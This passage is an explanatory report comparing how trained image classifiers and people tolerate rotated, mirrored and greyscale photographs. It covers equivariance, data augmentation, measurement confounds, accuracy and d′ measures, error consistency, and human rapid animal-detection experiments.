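# Do trained networks tolerate rotated, mirrored and grey images the way people do?

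## The question, and what a reader needs to follow it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to a category, such as "dog" or "truck". Most current classifiers are artificial neural networks, which process an image through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training on labelled photographs sets the numerical values, called weights, that those steps use. The better networks have matched people's accuracy on ordinary photographs for about a decade. People can also recognise what a photograph shows when it is upside down, mirrored left to right, or grey, usually with little effort. Vision scientists and machine-learning researchers want to know whether trained networks tolerate these changes as well as people do, and whether networks that do also resemble human vision in any deeper way.

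*Ultrafast Image Categorization in Biology and Neural Models* (Jérémie and Perrinet, 2023) makes the most direct claim that networks match people. Jérémie and Perrinet took VGG16, a network trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories, re-trained it to detect animals, and compared its accuracy with published results on people. They concluded that a re-trained network may cope with rotated, mirrored and grey pictures about as well as people do. Other evidence only partly supports this. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) gave the same pictures to people and to networks. People and networks did about equally well on grey pictures, but people did clearly better on rotated ones. These networks had kept their original training, so both results may be right.

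The answer matters to neuroscientists because they use such networks as models of the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas from the primary visual cortex to the temporal lobe that supports object recognition. A network that recognizes upright photographs but fails on tilted ones is a poor model of that ability. One that handles both is a better candidate, though similar scores are weak evidence that networks and brains work alike. Reznik and Sipper (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied classifiers trained to resist a different kind of change, small pixel alterations that an attacker designs to fool them. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of these classifiers confidently disagreed, and collected judgments from 60 people. The classifiers predicted the human answers better than chance, but less well than the majority vote of other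 participants did.

The answer affects how far we can trust these networks in practice, because cameras tilt and some pictures, such as a pathologist's tissue slides, have no right way up. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (Kul and Wills, 2026) cites ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in odd positions and against unexpected backgrounds. Convolutional networks (the older of the two main designs, explained below) get about 70% of pictures right on ImageNet, the standard collection, but roughly 30% on ObjectNet. The human lead has since narrowed. On the distorted images of *LAION-C* (2025), the best models match the best human observers or beat them by a wide margin. Those distortions include mosaics and pasted stickers but no rotations or flips, so the results don't answer this report's question.

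### Three ways to change a picture

Imagine a photograph of a dog that stands on grass, with sky above it, and faces left.

An in-plane rotation turns the flat picture around its centre. After a quarter turn clockwise, the grass runs down the left edge and the dog's nose points up. After a half turn, or inversion, the grass is at the top, the dog's legs point up, and the dog faces right. Rotation in depth instead turns the dog itself, which brings new parts of the animal into view.

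A horizontal flip exchanges left and right, so the dog still stands on grass but now faces right. A vertical flip exchanges top and bottom, so the grass is at the top and the dog's legs point up, as in an inversion, but the dog still faces left. Turning the print round restores an inverted photograph, but no rotation can undo a vertical flip.

A computer stores a picture as a table of numbers. Geirhos and colleagues made their half turn by reversing the order of both the rows and the columns. A vertical flip reverses only the rows, and a horizontal flip reverses only the columns, so a half turn followed by a horizontal flip gives a vertical flip. The difference between a half turn and a vertical flip may matter little for a picture of a dog, since a dog facing right is as ordinary as one facing left, but it matters a good deal for a written word.

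Converting an image to greyscale keeps the lightness of each point and discards its colour. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and networks take all three as input, so Geirhos and colleagues copied the single grey value into each channel. Outlines and textures mostly survive, but boundaries marked only by colour disappear, such as the one between a brown dog and green grass of equal lightness.

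### Tolerance, invariance and equivariance

Tolerance is how little performance falls when an image is altered but still shows the same thing. *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing*, a study of brain responses to objects, uses the word because tolerance comes in degrees. Invariance is the extreme case, in which the response does not change at all. Many authors write "robustness" when they mean tolerance, and some write "invariance" when the response changes only a little.

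Equivariance describes a response that does change, but in a regular way that mirrors the change in the image. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, define it as follows. Let x be an image, g a transformation such as a flip, and φ(x) the numbers that a network computes from the image. The network is equivariant to g if there is a map M such that

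φ(gx) ≈ M φ(x)

for every image x. The same M has to work for all images, and it should be simple. If M leaves everything as it is, the network is invariant, so invariance is a special case.

A good classifier's final answer should be invariant to an object's position and angle, but its early stages need to keep track of both. Cohen and Welling (2016) explain why in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*. If the early stages detected an eye, a nose and two ears but not their positions or angles, later stages could not tell a dog's face from a jumble of its parts.

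### How a convolutional network classifies a picture

A convolutional network passes the picture through a series of layers. Each layer uses filters, which are small grids of weights. The computer places a filter over one spot of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It repeats this at every position. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the picture contains the pattern that the filter fits. The network then sets negative values to zero.

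Each layer has many filters, each of which produces a map, and the next layer's filters run over those maps. Filters in the first layer typically match edges and patches of colour, and later ones match combinations such as fur or an ear. Between some layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which makes the maps coarser. VGG16 has thirteen convolutional layers in five blocks. The number of maps grows from 64 to 512 while the grid shrinks to 7 by 7. A few final layers turn these maps into a thousand scores, one per category, and the network's answer is the category with the highest score. During training, the computer compares the scores with the correct label and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, over many passes through the training images (1.3 million in ImageNet).

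The same filters run over the whole picture, so if the dog moves to the right, its ear produces the same high value further to the right on the same map. The layers are therefore equivariant to shifts, and pooling and the final layers then make the answer nearly invariant. In practice the equivariance is imperfect. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, trace much of the error to aliasing, in which detail too fine for a coarse grid appears as a false coarse pattern.

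Rotation gets no such help, as a small filter shows. Suppose a filter has weights of +1 in its two upper cells and −1 in its two lower cells, so that it fits a bright area above a dark one, such as sky above the dog's back. On a patch with ones above and zeros below, the sum is 2. If the patch is turned by 90 degrees, with the ones in the right-hand column, the sum is 0. If it is turned by 180 degrees, the sum is −2, which the next step sets to zero. The edge is still in the picture, but this filter no longer responds to it. Cohen and Welling prove the general rule that filtering a rotated picture gives the same map as filtering the original with the filter turned the opposite way, except that the map is also rotated. If a network happens to learn rotated copies of its filters, the copies swap roles when the picture turns, and the set of maps as a whole is equivariant. The ordinary design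 doesn't guarantee that a network will learn these copies, so Cohen and Welling built networks that apply every filter in four orientations, or in eight with mirror images.

Similarly, a filter that subtracts the red value from the green one responds strongly to grass but gives exactly zero on a grey picture, where the two values are equal. A network that relied on such filters to find animals would lose that cue and have to use shape and texture instead.

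### Where a transformer differs

The vision transformer is the main alternative to the convolutional network. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced its standard form. It cuts the picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, so a 224 by 224 pixel picture yields 196 patches. The same learned weights turn each patch into a list of numbers, and the network adds a position code to it, which is another learned list that differs for each patch position.

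In the next step, called attention, the network computes a query, a key and a value from each patch's list. It compares each patch's query with the keys of all the patches, converts the similarities into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mixture of values to the patch's list. The network can thus combine information from a patch with an ear and a patch with a tail on the far side of the picture in a single step. After a dozen or more such layers, a last layer produces the category scores.

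A vision transformer has less built-in knowledge of pictures than a convolutional network. Its position codes carry no information about the two-dimensional layout at the start of training, so it has to learn from examples which patches are neighbours. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone, transformers scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks, but with 14 million to 300 million training images they matched or beat them. Rotating an image turns the contents of each patch and also pairs the patch with the position code of a different place. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, note that standard transformers have no explicit rotation or mirror symmetry and depend on large datasets and altered copies of training images to learn it.

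Studies disagree about which design ends up more equivariant after training. Gruver and colleagues measured hundreds of trained models and found that transformers can become more equivariant than convolutional networks, and that larger and more accurate models tend to be more equivariant regardless of design. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) reports that convolutional networks are more equivariant than transformers among the models it compares. Different measures may explain some of the disagreement. Gruver and colleagues computed the effect of vanishingly small changes, while the 2023 work scored individual features inside the network and included quarter turns among its transformations. Either way, a network's tolerance of rotation depends heavily on its training.

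### Augmentation and re-training

Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images under their original labels. A flipped photograph of a dog is still labelled "dog", so training pushes the weights towards giving both versions the same answer. Horizontal flips have long been a standard choice because a mirrored photograph usually looks like another ordinary photograph. Vertical flips and large rotations have not been standard, because few photographs are taken upside down.

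AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of work, tolerates horizontal flips much better than vertical flips or quarter turns. Lenc and Vedaldi found that it mislabelled 43% of ordinary test images and 44% of horizontally flipped ones, but 75% after a vertical flip and 75% after a quarter turn. They also estimated that 99.6% of the feature maps in its last convolutional layer were approximately invariant to horizontal flips, against 18% for vertical flips and 22% for quarter turns. They point out that its training did not include vertical flips. A comparison with people therefore has to take account of which altered copies a network was trained on, because it may tolerate exactly those changes and few others. *Roto-Translation Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020), a study of tissue images, argues that training on altered copies, known as augmentation, uses up network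 capacity on geometry and still does not guarantee rotation invariance.

Re-training, or transfer learning, adapts a network from one task to another. The researcher usually replaces the last layer, which gives a thousand category scores, with a new one that has as many outputs as the new task needs. Jérémie and Perrinet needed a single output, the probability that the picture contains an animal. In the version that needs the least computation, which Kul and Wills also used, the earlier layers stay frozen and only the new layer learns. Re-training can then change only how the network weighs the features that the existing filters extract. Researchers can also augment the images during re-training. For one version of their network, Jérémie and Perrinet rotated every training image by a random angle, and flipped or greyed some at random.

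### Why people get only a glimpse

A standard classifier processes a picture in one forward pass, from input to output with no loops. Human vision begins with a similar pass, the feedforward sweep, but more processing follows. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, every forward connection in the ventral stream has one or more counterparts that run backwards or sideways. A person with enough time can also move their eyes and think again. To make the comparison fairer, experimenters show the picture briefly and follow it at once with a backward mask, a meaningless pattern that interrupts this later processing.

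VanRullen (2008), in *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, sets out the classic evidence that the first wave is enough for simple categorisation. In one experiment, people had to press a button as fast as they could for the letter P and hold back for B or R. On some trials a P appeared for 26 milliseconds, then a B or R replaced it for another 26. Viewers were aware only of the second letter. Yet their quickest responses, over a window of about 30 milliseconds, followed the hidden P as if no second letter had appeared. VanRullen takes this to mean that these early responses rested on the first wave alone, and that the signal from the second letter never caught up with it.

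Display time varies between studies and affects how accurately people recognise the pictures. In *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition*, each picture appeared for 25 milliseconds, followed by a blank of equal length and then a noise mask. Geirhos and colleagues showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask for another 200. Kul and Wills used both 50 and 200 milliseconds, and people's accuracy rose from 86% to 92% with the longer display.

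The longer displays probably allow more than one sweep of processing. Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, recorded brain activity while people viewed objects, with a mask either 17 or 600 milliseconds after the picture. The early mask reduced recurrent activity, the signals that travel backwards and sideways, and activity in the two conditions differed from about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. A mask at 200 milliseconds therefore comes too late to block all recurrent activity. If people do better than a network on rotated pictures with such displays, some of their lead may come from recurrent processing that the network lacks.

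## How robustness is measured and set against human data

A tolerance test measures how much an observer's performance falls when pictures are altered. The result depends on details such as what fills the corners of a rotated photograph. A careless choice can make people and networks seem to differ when they don't, or hide a real difference.

### A transformation test, step by step

Robustness is best measured on photographs the network has not seen, because it may get a familiar one right partly from memory. If that memory does not carry over to the rotated version, the upright score is too high and the loss from rotation looks too large. Geirhos and colleagues took their test pictures from ImageNet's training set, on which the three networks they tested had been trained. Jérémie and Perrinet downloaded theirs from the links that ImageNet supplies, so VGG16 may have been trained on some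 of them. With its original weights, VGG16 scored 99% at telling animal pictures from others in this set, and 95% on an older set of animal photographs. Memory may explain part of the difference, though the older photographs may just be harder.

The researcher then applies the change at several levels, which for rotation are different angles. Jérémie and Perrinet rotated their pictures by anything from −180 to +180 degrees, while Geirhos and colleagues used only quarter and half turns. Flips and greyscale are either applied or not. Geirhos and colleagues also converted their photographs to grey before almost every experiment, including the one on rotation, so their rotation results for both people and networks come from grey pictures.

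People and networks also need a common set of answers. ImageNet has separate labels for over a hundred dog breeds, but most people just say "dog". Geirhos and colleagues assigned ImageNet's fine labels to sixteen everyday categories using WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a beagle is a kind of dog. They added up the network's probabilities for all the dog breeds, did the same for the other fifteen categories, and took the category with the highest sum as the network's answer. They ignored labels that belonged to none of the sixteen.

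*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) averaged the probabilities within each category instead of adding them. Suppose a network spreads 30% evenly over a hundred breeds of dog and puts 20% on the only label of another category. Adding favours the dog by 30% to 20%, while averaging favours the other category by 20% to 0.3%. Networks are often less certain about altered pictures and spread their probabilities more thinly, so the choice of rule may matter most on the pictures being tested. Retraining a network to choose directly among the categories given to people avoids the problem.

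Finally, the researcher plots the share of correct answers at each angle, with one curve for people and one for the network. A flat curve means high tolerance, but an average can hide erratic results on single pictures. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) plotted which angles fooled ImageNet classifiers for fifty individual photographs. These angles were scattered, so a network could be right at one angle, wrong at a slightly larger one and right again beyond that.

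### What a rotation does besides turning the picture

A quarter turn only rearranges the pixels of a square picture, but any oblique angle also pushes the corners out of the frame and leaves empty triangles in their place. At 45 degrees, the four triangles cover about 17% of the area. Software usually fills them with black. A network that wasn't trained on images with black triangles may make errors because of them or because of the missing content, and the researcher would then wrongly attribute those errors to the rotation.

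Engstrom and colleagues checked this with ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Random rotations of up to 30 degrees cut its ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 68%, and combining them with small random shifts cut it to 63%. They then trained a network on photographs with a black margin wide enough that no rotation or shift pushed anything out of view. Its accuracy fell even further under the same combination, from 74% to 47%, so lost content can't explain the original drop. They also tried filling the gaps with a reflection of the picture instead of black. A network trained with one filling lost a good deal of accuracy when tested with the other, so studies need to report which filling they used.

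There are two common ways to avoid empty corners. One is to cut the largest upright rectangle out of the rotated photograph. At 45 degrees this keeps only half the area of a square picture, and scaling the rectangle back up magnifies its contents about 1.4 times, so zoom and lost background can also affect the measured accuracy. The other is to keep only the central circle of each picture, as *Compensating for Large In-Plane Rotations in Natural Images* (2016) recommends. The circle holds 79% of the square's area and the same content at every angle, so the comparison isolates the effect of rotation as long as the upright pictures are cropped the same way.

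Interpolation is a subtler problem. After an oblique turn, the points of the new pixel grid fall between the old ones, so the computer estimates each value from its neighbours, which blurs the picture slightly. The accuracy curves of Jérémie and Perrinet peak at every multiple of 90 degrees, where a rotation needs no interpolation and leaves no empty corners, which may explain the peaks. Jérémie and Perrinet suggest that the peaks come from the weights VGG16 learned in its original training. That is also possible, since photographs are full of horizontal and vertical edges, and a quarter turn maps these onto each other. The curves alone can't distinguish these explanations. One control would be to turn upright pictures by 45 degrees and back, show the network only the central circle, and measure how much its accuracy drops.

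Rotating an image can leave a trace that reveals the angle. JPEG compresses pictures in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves a faint grid that turns with the photograph. In *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, Woehrer (2026) trained networks to judge how far a photograph had been turned, and tested one of them on pure noise textures, which have no right way up. When the textures had never been compressed, 13% of the network's answers fell within 5 degrees of the true angle, ignoring quarter turns, compared with 11% expected by chance. When he had compressed them heavily before rotating them, 96% did. On real photographs, the same network was off by 2.8 degrees on average, but by 24.5 degrees when Woehrer saved each rotated test picture as a JPEG again, which lays an upright grid over the tilted one. He recommends saving every rotated training picture as a JPEG again and varying the interpolation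 method at random.

A classifier has less use for knowing the angle, because tilting a dog doesn't change its label. But a classifier trained on rotated copies might learn to detect the angle from the pixel grid and correct for it. It would then look more tolerant when tested on images rotated by software than on photographs taken with a tilted camera.

### Networks that have practised the change

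Geirhos and colleagues trained networks directly on distorted images, one distortion per network. Each network far outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on one kind of pixel noise performed close to chance on another kind that looks much the same to people.

This bears on Jérémie and Perrinet's claim, because the two versions of their network that stayed accurate at all angles had trained on altered copies of images. One trained on the same changes used in the test, and the other on a standard mixture of sixteen kinds of alteration. Such networks still belong in the comparison, since people have also seen many things at odd angles. But a study should report scores for networks trained with and without the change. The first score measures what the design can learn, and the second measures what it picks up from ordinary photographs.

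### From accuracy to loss

Let A₀ be accuracy on the unaltered pictures and A₁ accuracy on the altered ones. The two simplest measures of tolerance are

accuracy loss = A₀ − A₁

relative accuracy = A₁ / A₀

Suppose a person gets 90% right on upright pictures and 88% on rotated ones, while a network gets 98% and 88%. Both have the same rotated score, but the person has lost 2 percentage points and the network 10, and their relative accuracies (rotated divided by upright) are 0.98 and 0.90. Whether the network matches the person depends on whether the comparison uses the rotated score or the loss. Rotated accuracy alone doesn't show how much each one lost.

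The loss in accuracy can also mislead on its own, so the upright and rotated scores both need to be reported. When Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on randomly rotated and shifted copies of images, it scored 66% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 69% on randomly rotated ones. Its accuracy on rotated pictures was barely better than the standard network's 68%, and its accuracy on upright pictures was ten points lower, yet its negative loss would suggest perfect tolerance of rotation.

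Both measures also ignore chance. With two answers, such as "animal" and "no animal", guessing gives 50%. With sixteen it gives 6.25%. A fall from 90% to 60% is a near-collapse in the first case, as only 10 of the 40 points above chance are left, but in the second about two thirds of the performance above chance survives. Writing c for the chance level, a researcher can correct for this with

relative accuracy above chance = (A₁ − c) / (A₀ − c)

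For the invented observers in a two-answer task, this gives 0.95 for the person and 0.79 for the network.

Accuracy also mixes two things: how well an observer can tell the classes apart, and how readily they choose one answer. D-prime, written d′, separates them. In an animal-detection task, the hit rate H is the share of animal pictures to which the observer answers "animal", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of other pictures to which they give the same answer. Then

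d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. So z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.88) is about 1.17. An observer who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates and a d′ of zero.

Suppose neither invented observer favours one answer. An accuracy of 88% then means 88% hits and 12% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 2z(0.88), or 2.35. An observer who says "animal" too readily could reach the same accuracy with 98% hits and 22% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 2.83. This observer is better at telling the pictures apart, but accuracy alone would not show the difference.

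| Invented example, two answers | Person | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, upright | 90% | 98% |
| Accuracy, rotated | 88% | 88% |
| Accuracy loss | 2 points | 10 points |
| Relative accuracy | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Relative accuracy above chance | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| d′, upright | 2.56 | 4.11 |
| d′, rotated | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Fall in d′ | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The network's loss is about eight times the person's when measured in d′ and five times when measured in accuracy. The ratios differ because d′ stretches the scale near 100%. This is reasonable, because going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, but it makes d′ unstable there. One more percentage point of accuracy adds 0.1 to d′ at 88% and more than 0.5 at 98%, and a perfect score gives an infinite d′.

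Plain accuracy also becomes less informative near 100%, which is known as a ceiling effect. If the upright task is so easy that both observers get nearly everything right, their scores cannot show differences between them. People's own ceiling is below 100% because they blink, lose concentration or click too late. Geirhos and colleagues counted trials without a click, about 2% of the total, as errors. These errors have nothing to do with the picture, and they lower a person's upright and rotated scores by similar amounts.

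### Whether they fail on the same pictures

Two observers can have equal accuracy and make completely different mistakes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced error consistency to measure this. It uses Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between raters, and considers only whether each answer was right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of pictures on which both observers were right or both were wrong. Some agreement comes about by chance, and more of it when both are accurate. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and the errors are unrelated, then

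expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the two observers succeed and fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose the invented person and network, both at 88% on the rotated pictures, agree on 85% of them. If their errors were unrelated, the expected agreement would be 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.789, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.29. In a set of 1,000 rotated pictures, both would be right on 805 and both wrong on 45, and each would be right on 75 that the other got wrong. With unrelated errors, both would be wrong on only about 14. So some pictures are hard for both, but the person recognised most of the pictures that the network got wrong.

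Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) give kappa a more intuitive meaning in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They imagine that one observer copies the other's result on some share of the pictures and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied. The invented network behaves as if it had copied the person's successes and failures on 29% of the pictures. Measured values tend to be in this region. On the distorted images of *LAION-C*, kappa between networks and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

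Agreement can look much higher when it is not corrected for chance. Jérémie and Perrinet report a picture-by-picture correspondence of about 0.84 between their network and people on the older set of animal photographs, which they describe as high but do not correct for chance. People scored 80% on that set and the re-trained network 88%. If 0.84 is the share of pictures on which both were right or both wrong, those scores would produce agreement of 0.73 by chance alone, and kappa would be about 0.41. That is clearly above zero and at the upper end of what others have measured.

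Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann treat high consistency as a necessary but not sufficient condition for two observers using the same strategy. Observers with the same strategy should fail on the same pictures, but observers with different strategies may do so too, for instance because some pictures are bad.

One weakness of kappa that matters for rotated and grey pictures is that unequal accuracies limit how high it can go. If one observer is perfect, kappa is zero whatever the other does. On the upright pictures, the invented person scores 90% and the network 98%. Even if the person also missed every picture that the network missed, they would agree on only 92% of the pictures, expected agreement would be 88.4%, and kappa would be 0.31. A kappa of 0.29 would therefore be almost as high as possible on the upright pictures but far below the maximum of 1 on the rotated ones, and a researcher who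 found 0.29 on both could wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

The second weakness is noise. Klein and colleagues estimated it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the trials at random, with repeats allowed, and recomputing kappa each time. They also simulated observers with known accuracy and consistency. With 400 trials, the 95% interval for kappa was still about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks in earlier work, and it was wider for observers close to perfect. For the invented kappa of 0.29, a standard large-sample formula gives an interval from 0.16 to 0.42 with 400 pictures, and from 0.20 to 0.37 with 1,000.

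Klein and colleagues then re-examined model-vs-human, a public benchmark containing the answers of people and 52 networks to distorted pictures. The main finding held, because people agreed with each other more than networks agreed with people. Most differences between networks did not hold, since each network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. In Brain-Score, a well-known ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten except the leader could have been second on this measure.

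They advise at least 1,000 trials per observer, and a task on which accuracy is around 75% and no higher than 90%. People often get about 90% of photographs right when the images are only rotated or grey, so a researcher who wants a reliable kappa for them may have to make the task harder in some other way, such as showing each image for less time.

### Grading a change by its difficulty for people

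The sizes of a half turn and a moderate blur are hard to compare because rotation is measured in degrees and blur in pixels. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose measuring each distortion by its effect on people. For fourteen of the experiments in model-vs-human, they compared people's accuracy under each distortion with their accuracy on undistorted pictures.

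Since accuracy bunches up near 100%, they first convert each person's accuracy a to its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out the high scores. They then compute a version of Glass's delta, a standard measure of effect size:

difficulty score = (mean logit on altered pictures − mean logit on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation on undistorted pictures

The mean logit for undistorted images is about 2.14, equivalent to an accuracy of 89 or 90%, and the standard deviation is 0.28. If everyone scored 88% on a set of altered images, the logit would be 1.99 and the difficulty score about −0.5. At 80%, the difficulty score would be −2.7. Xu and colleagues used a statistical clustering method to sort the scores into four groups, which they call reference, near, far and extreme. They leave out the extreme group when they compare errors because people were guessing.

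People's accuracy after a half turn was significantly different from their accuracy on undistorted pictures, but their accuracy after a quarter turn in either direction was not. The quarter-turn result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were only four people per condition and the significance threshold was a strict 0.01. The p-values for the two quarter turns were about 0.015 and 0.016, which would be significant under the usual threshold of 0.05. The more natural reading is that quarter turns slightly reduce accuracy.

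Greyscale has no separate score. Nearly all the pictures in these experiments are already grey, so Xu and colleagues include the greyscale condition in the undistorted baseline. The scale therefore assigns no difficulty to the loss of colour by construction, and it is not evidence that people tolerate grey pictures.

Xu and colleagues also found that difficulty shaped people's mistakes more than the type of distortion did. Two different distortions of similar difficulty tended to produce similar patterns of confusion, while mild and severe versions of one distortion often did not. Among 31 networks, convolutional ones made more human-like errors than vision transformers under mild distortions but less human-like errors under severe ones. Networks trained on pictures together with text were the most consistently human-like, but they still matched people less closely than people matched each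 other. So an average over many strong distortions is a poor guide to how human-like a network's errors are on a picture that is only turned on its side.

### What a fair comparison needs

People and networks should be tested on the same pictures. In their first experiments, Geirhos and colleagues showed people pictures 256 pixels wide but gave the networks only a central crop 224 pixels wide, about 77% of the area. In later experiments, they shrank the whole picture to 224 pixels for both. File format can matter too. Three people who repeated the low-contrast test with pictures in a lossless format scored 2.7 points higher than they had with JPEGs.

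People and networks should also choose from the same set of answers, since a network cannot answer "something else" unless it has an output for it. In *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, van Dyck and Gruber (2020) therefore made 65 people choose among seven kinds of monkey, ape and lemur, with no "other" option, so that people and networks had the same chance of a lucky guess. The display should also be brief and masked, but van Dyck and Gruber wanted careful answers, so they let people respond online at their own pace. Their study therefore compares networks with what human vision can do given time, which is legitimate but answers a different question from a test with brief, masked images.

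The number of observers and pictures also limits how small a difference an experiment can detect. In the rotation experiment of Geirhos and colleagues, each person saw 320 pictures at each angle. For one person who scores 90% upright and 88% rotated, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 5 points either way, so the 2-point loss could not be distinguished from no loss. The network's loss of 10 points would be clear. Averaging over five or six people helps, but a small human loss is still easy to mistake for none. Van Dyck and Gruber had many more people but only 21 pictures for each alteration, so each picture accounted for almost 5 points of a network's score. Adding observers would not reduce the uncertainty about the network, which comes from the small number of pictures.

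Some test conditions can't be made the same for networks and people. A network can classify the same photograph at every angle without remembering it. A person who has seen the upright version will remember it, so Geirhos and colleagues showed no picture to the same person twice. A network's drop in accuracy can therefore be measured on the same pictures at every angle, while each person's is measured on different pictures, which adds noise only to the human results. People also tire, and may improve with practice during the experiment, whereas a trained network gives the same answer to the same picture every time.

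The largest difference between networks and people is experience. A network trains on a known set of photographs, so a researcher can find out exactly how many were upside down. Nobody can do this for a person, who has spent decades looking at real objects, often with a tilted head. Van Dyck and Gruber, who took their approach to fairness from the psychologist Chaz Firestone, accept that a completely fair comparison may not be possible. In their own study, people and networks learned the seven categories from the same 105 pictures, but the networks had already trained on more than a million photographs, and the people had presumably already seen gorillas, one of the categories.

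## People detecting animals in rotated and grey photographs

Jérémie and Perrinet tested no people on rotated or grey pictures. Their claim that networks match people rests on earlier experiments in which people looked for an animal in a photograph shown for a few hundredths of a second. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot began this line of work in 1996, and Delorme, Richard and Fabre-Thorpe (2000) summarise the result in *Ultra-Rapid Categorisation of natural scenes does not rely on colour cues*. Viewers correctly classified 94% of photographs they had never seen, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds. Electrical activity at the front of the scalp began to differ between animal pictures and others about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

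People detect animals so quickly that there is little time for more than one pass through the visual system, which makes the task a natural comparison with a feedforward network. The task is also hard to solve with a single simple cue, since the animals may be fish, birds, reptiles or mammals, at any size and anywhere in the picture.

### Animals upside down

Jérémie and Perrinet cite Rousselet, Macé and Fabre-Thorpe (2003), *Is it an animal?*, as evidence that people tolerate geometric changes. In that experiment, 24 adults saw photographs of natural scenes for about 23 milliseconds each. They lifted a finger from a pad as fast as they could if the scene contained an animal, and otherwise kept it there. In separate blocks they did the same for human faces, usually shown as part of a whole person. Half the pictures in each block contained the target. Half of the others contained the target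 of the other task, so a quarter of the pictures in the animal blocks showed people.

Rousselet and colleagues rotated half of the pictures by 180 degrees and mixed them randomly with the upright ones, so viewers could not prepare for an upside-down scene. No viewer saw the same picture twice, but across the group every picture appeared both upright and upside down. Rotating by 180 degrees also leaves no empty corners that could distract viewers.

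Accuracy in the animal task fell from 96.3% for upright photographs to 94.8% for inverted ones, and mean reaction time rose from 382 to 395 milliseconds. When the targets were people, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 94.7% and mean reaction time rose from 382 to 405 milliseconds. The losses are small but real. Each condition had more than 9,200 trials, and if these are treated as independent, the 1.5-point loss for animals has a margin of error of about 0.6 points.

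Inverting the photographs caused different errors in the two tasks. When the target was an animal, inversion mostly increased false alarms, which rose from 6.1% of upright scenes without animals to 8.3% of inverted ones. Viewers still detected 97.9% of inverted animals, against 98.7% of upright ones. When the target was a person, false alarms did not change, but viewers detected 93.9% of inverted targets, against 97.5% of upright ones. Calculated from these group averages, d′ fell by about 0.35 for animals (from 3.77 to 3.42) and 0.4 for people.

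Rousselet and colleagues looked for the first moment at which correct responses clearly outnumbered false alarms. With all viewers pooled, this came at 260 milliseconds in every condition. From there, performance rose more slowly for inverted pictures than for upright ones. Within single viewers, the earliest reliable response to animals came a little later for inverted pictures, at 348 milliseconds on average instead of 333.

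Rousselet and colleagues explain this by how quickly evidence builds up. In their account, a viewer responds once the total activity of neurons tuned to animals reaches some threshold. Most people have seen far more upright animals than inverted ones, so more of these neurons, and more selective ones, respond to the upright view. Both views start to drive the neurons at the same time, but activity takes slightly longer to reach the threshold for the inverted view. Rousselet and colleagues think it unlikely that people mentally turn an inverted object upright before they recognise it, as an older idea holds, because inversion slowed responses by at most about 20 milliseconds. They did not record from neurons, so their account is a hypothesis that fits the reaction times.

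A second experiment used close-ups of animal and human faces, while the other pictures showed dolls, statues, flowers and other head-like shapes. Inversion again had little effect. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.9% for animal faces and from 97.7% to 97.2% for human ones, and responses slowed by 10 and 14 milliseconds respectively.

This result concerns detecting whether an animal or a person is present. Inversion impairs people's ability to tell one face from another much more. The experiment also tested only two orientations, and a half turn is a special case.

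### Sixteen orientations

Turning a photograph by 180 degrees changes where everything in it is, but not the number of edges at each orientation. A horizontal edge is still horizontal, and an edge leaning 30 degrees to the right still leans 30 degrees to the right. If these counts tend to differ between photographs of animals and photographs of, say, beaches and buildings, a viewer could use them to guess whether a picture contains an animal without recognising anything in it. Such a viewer would do equally well on upright and inverted pictures, so Rousselet and colleagues' experiment could not detect this strategy.

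Counting edges by orientation fails at other angles. A quarter turn swaps the horizontal and vertical counts, and a 45-degree turn moves both to the slanted orientations. A beach with a long horizon would then have the edge counts of a quite different scene.

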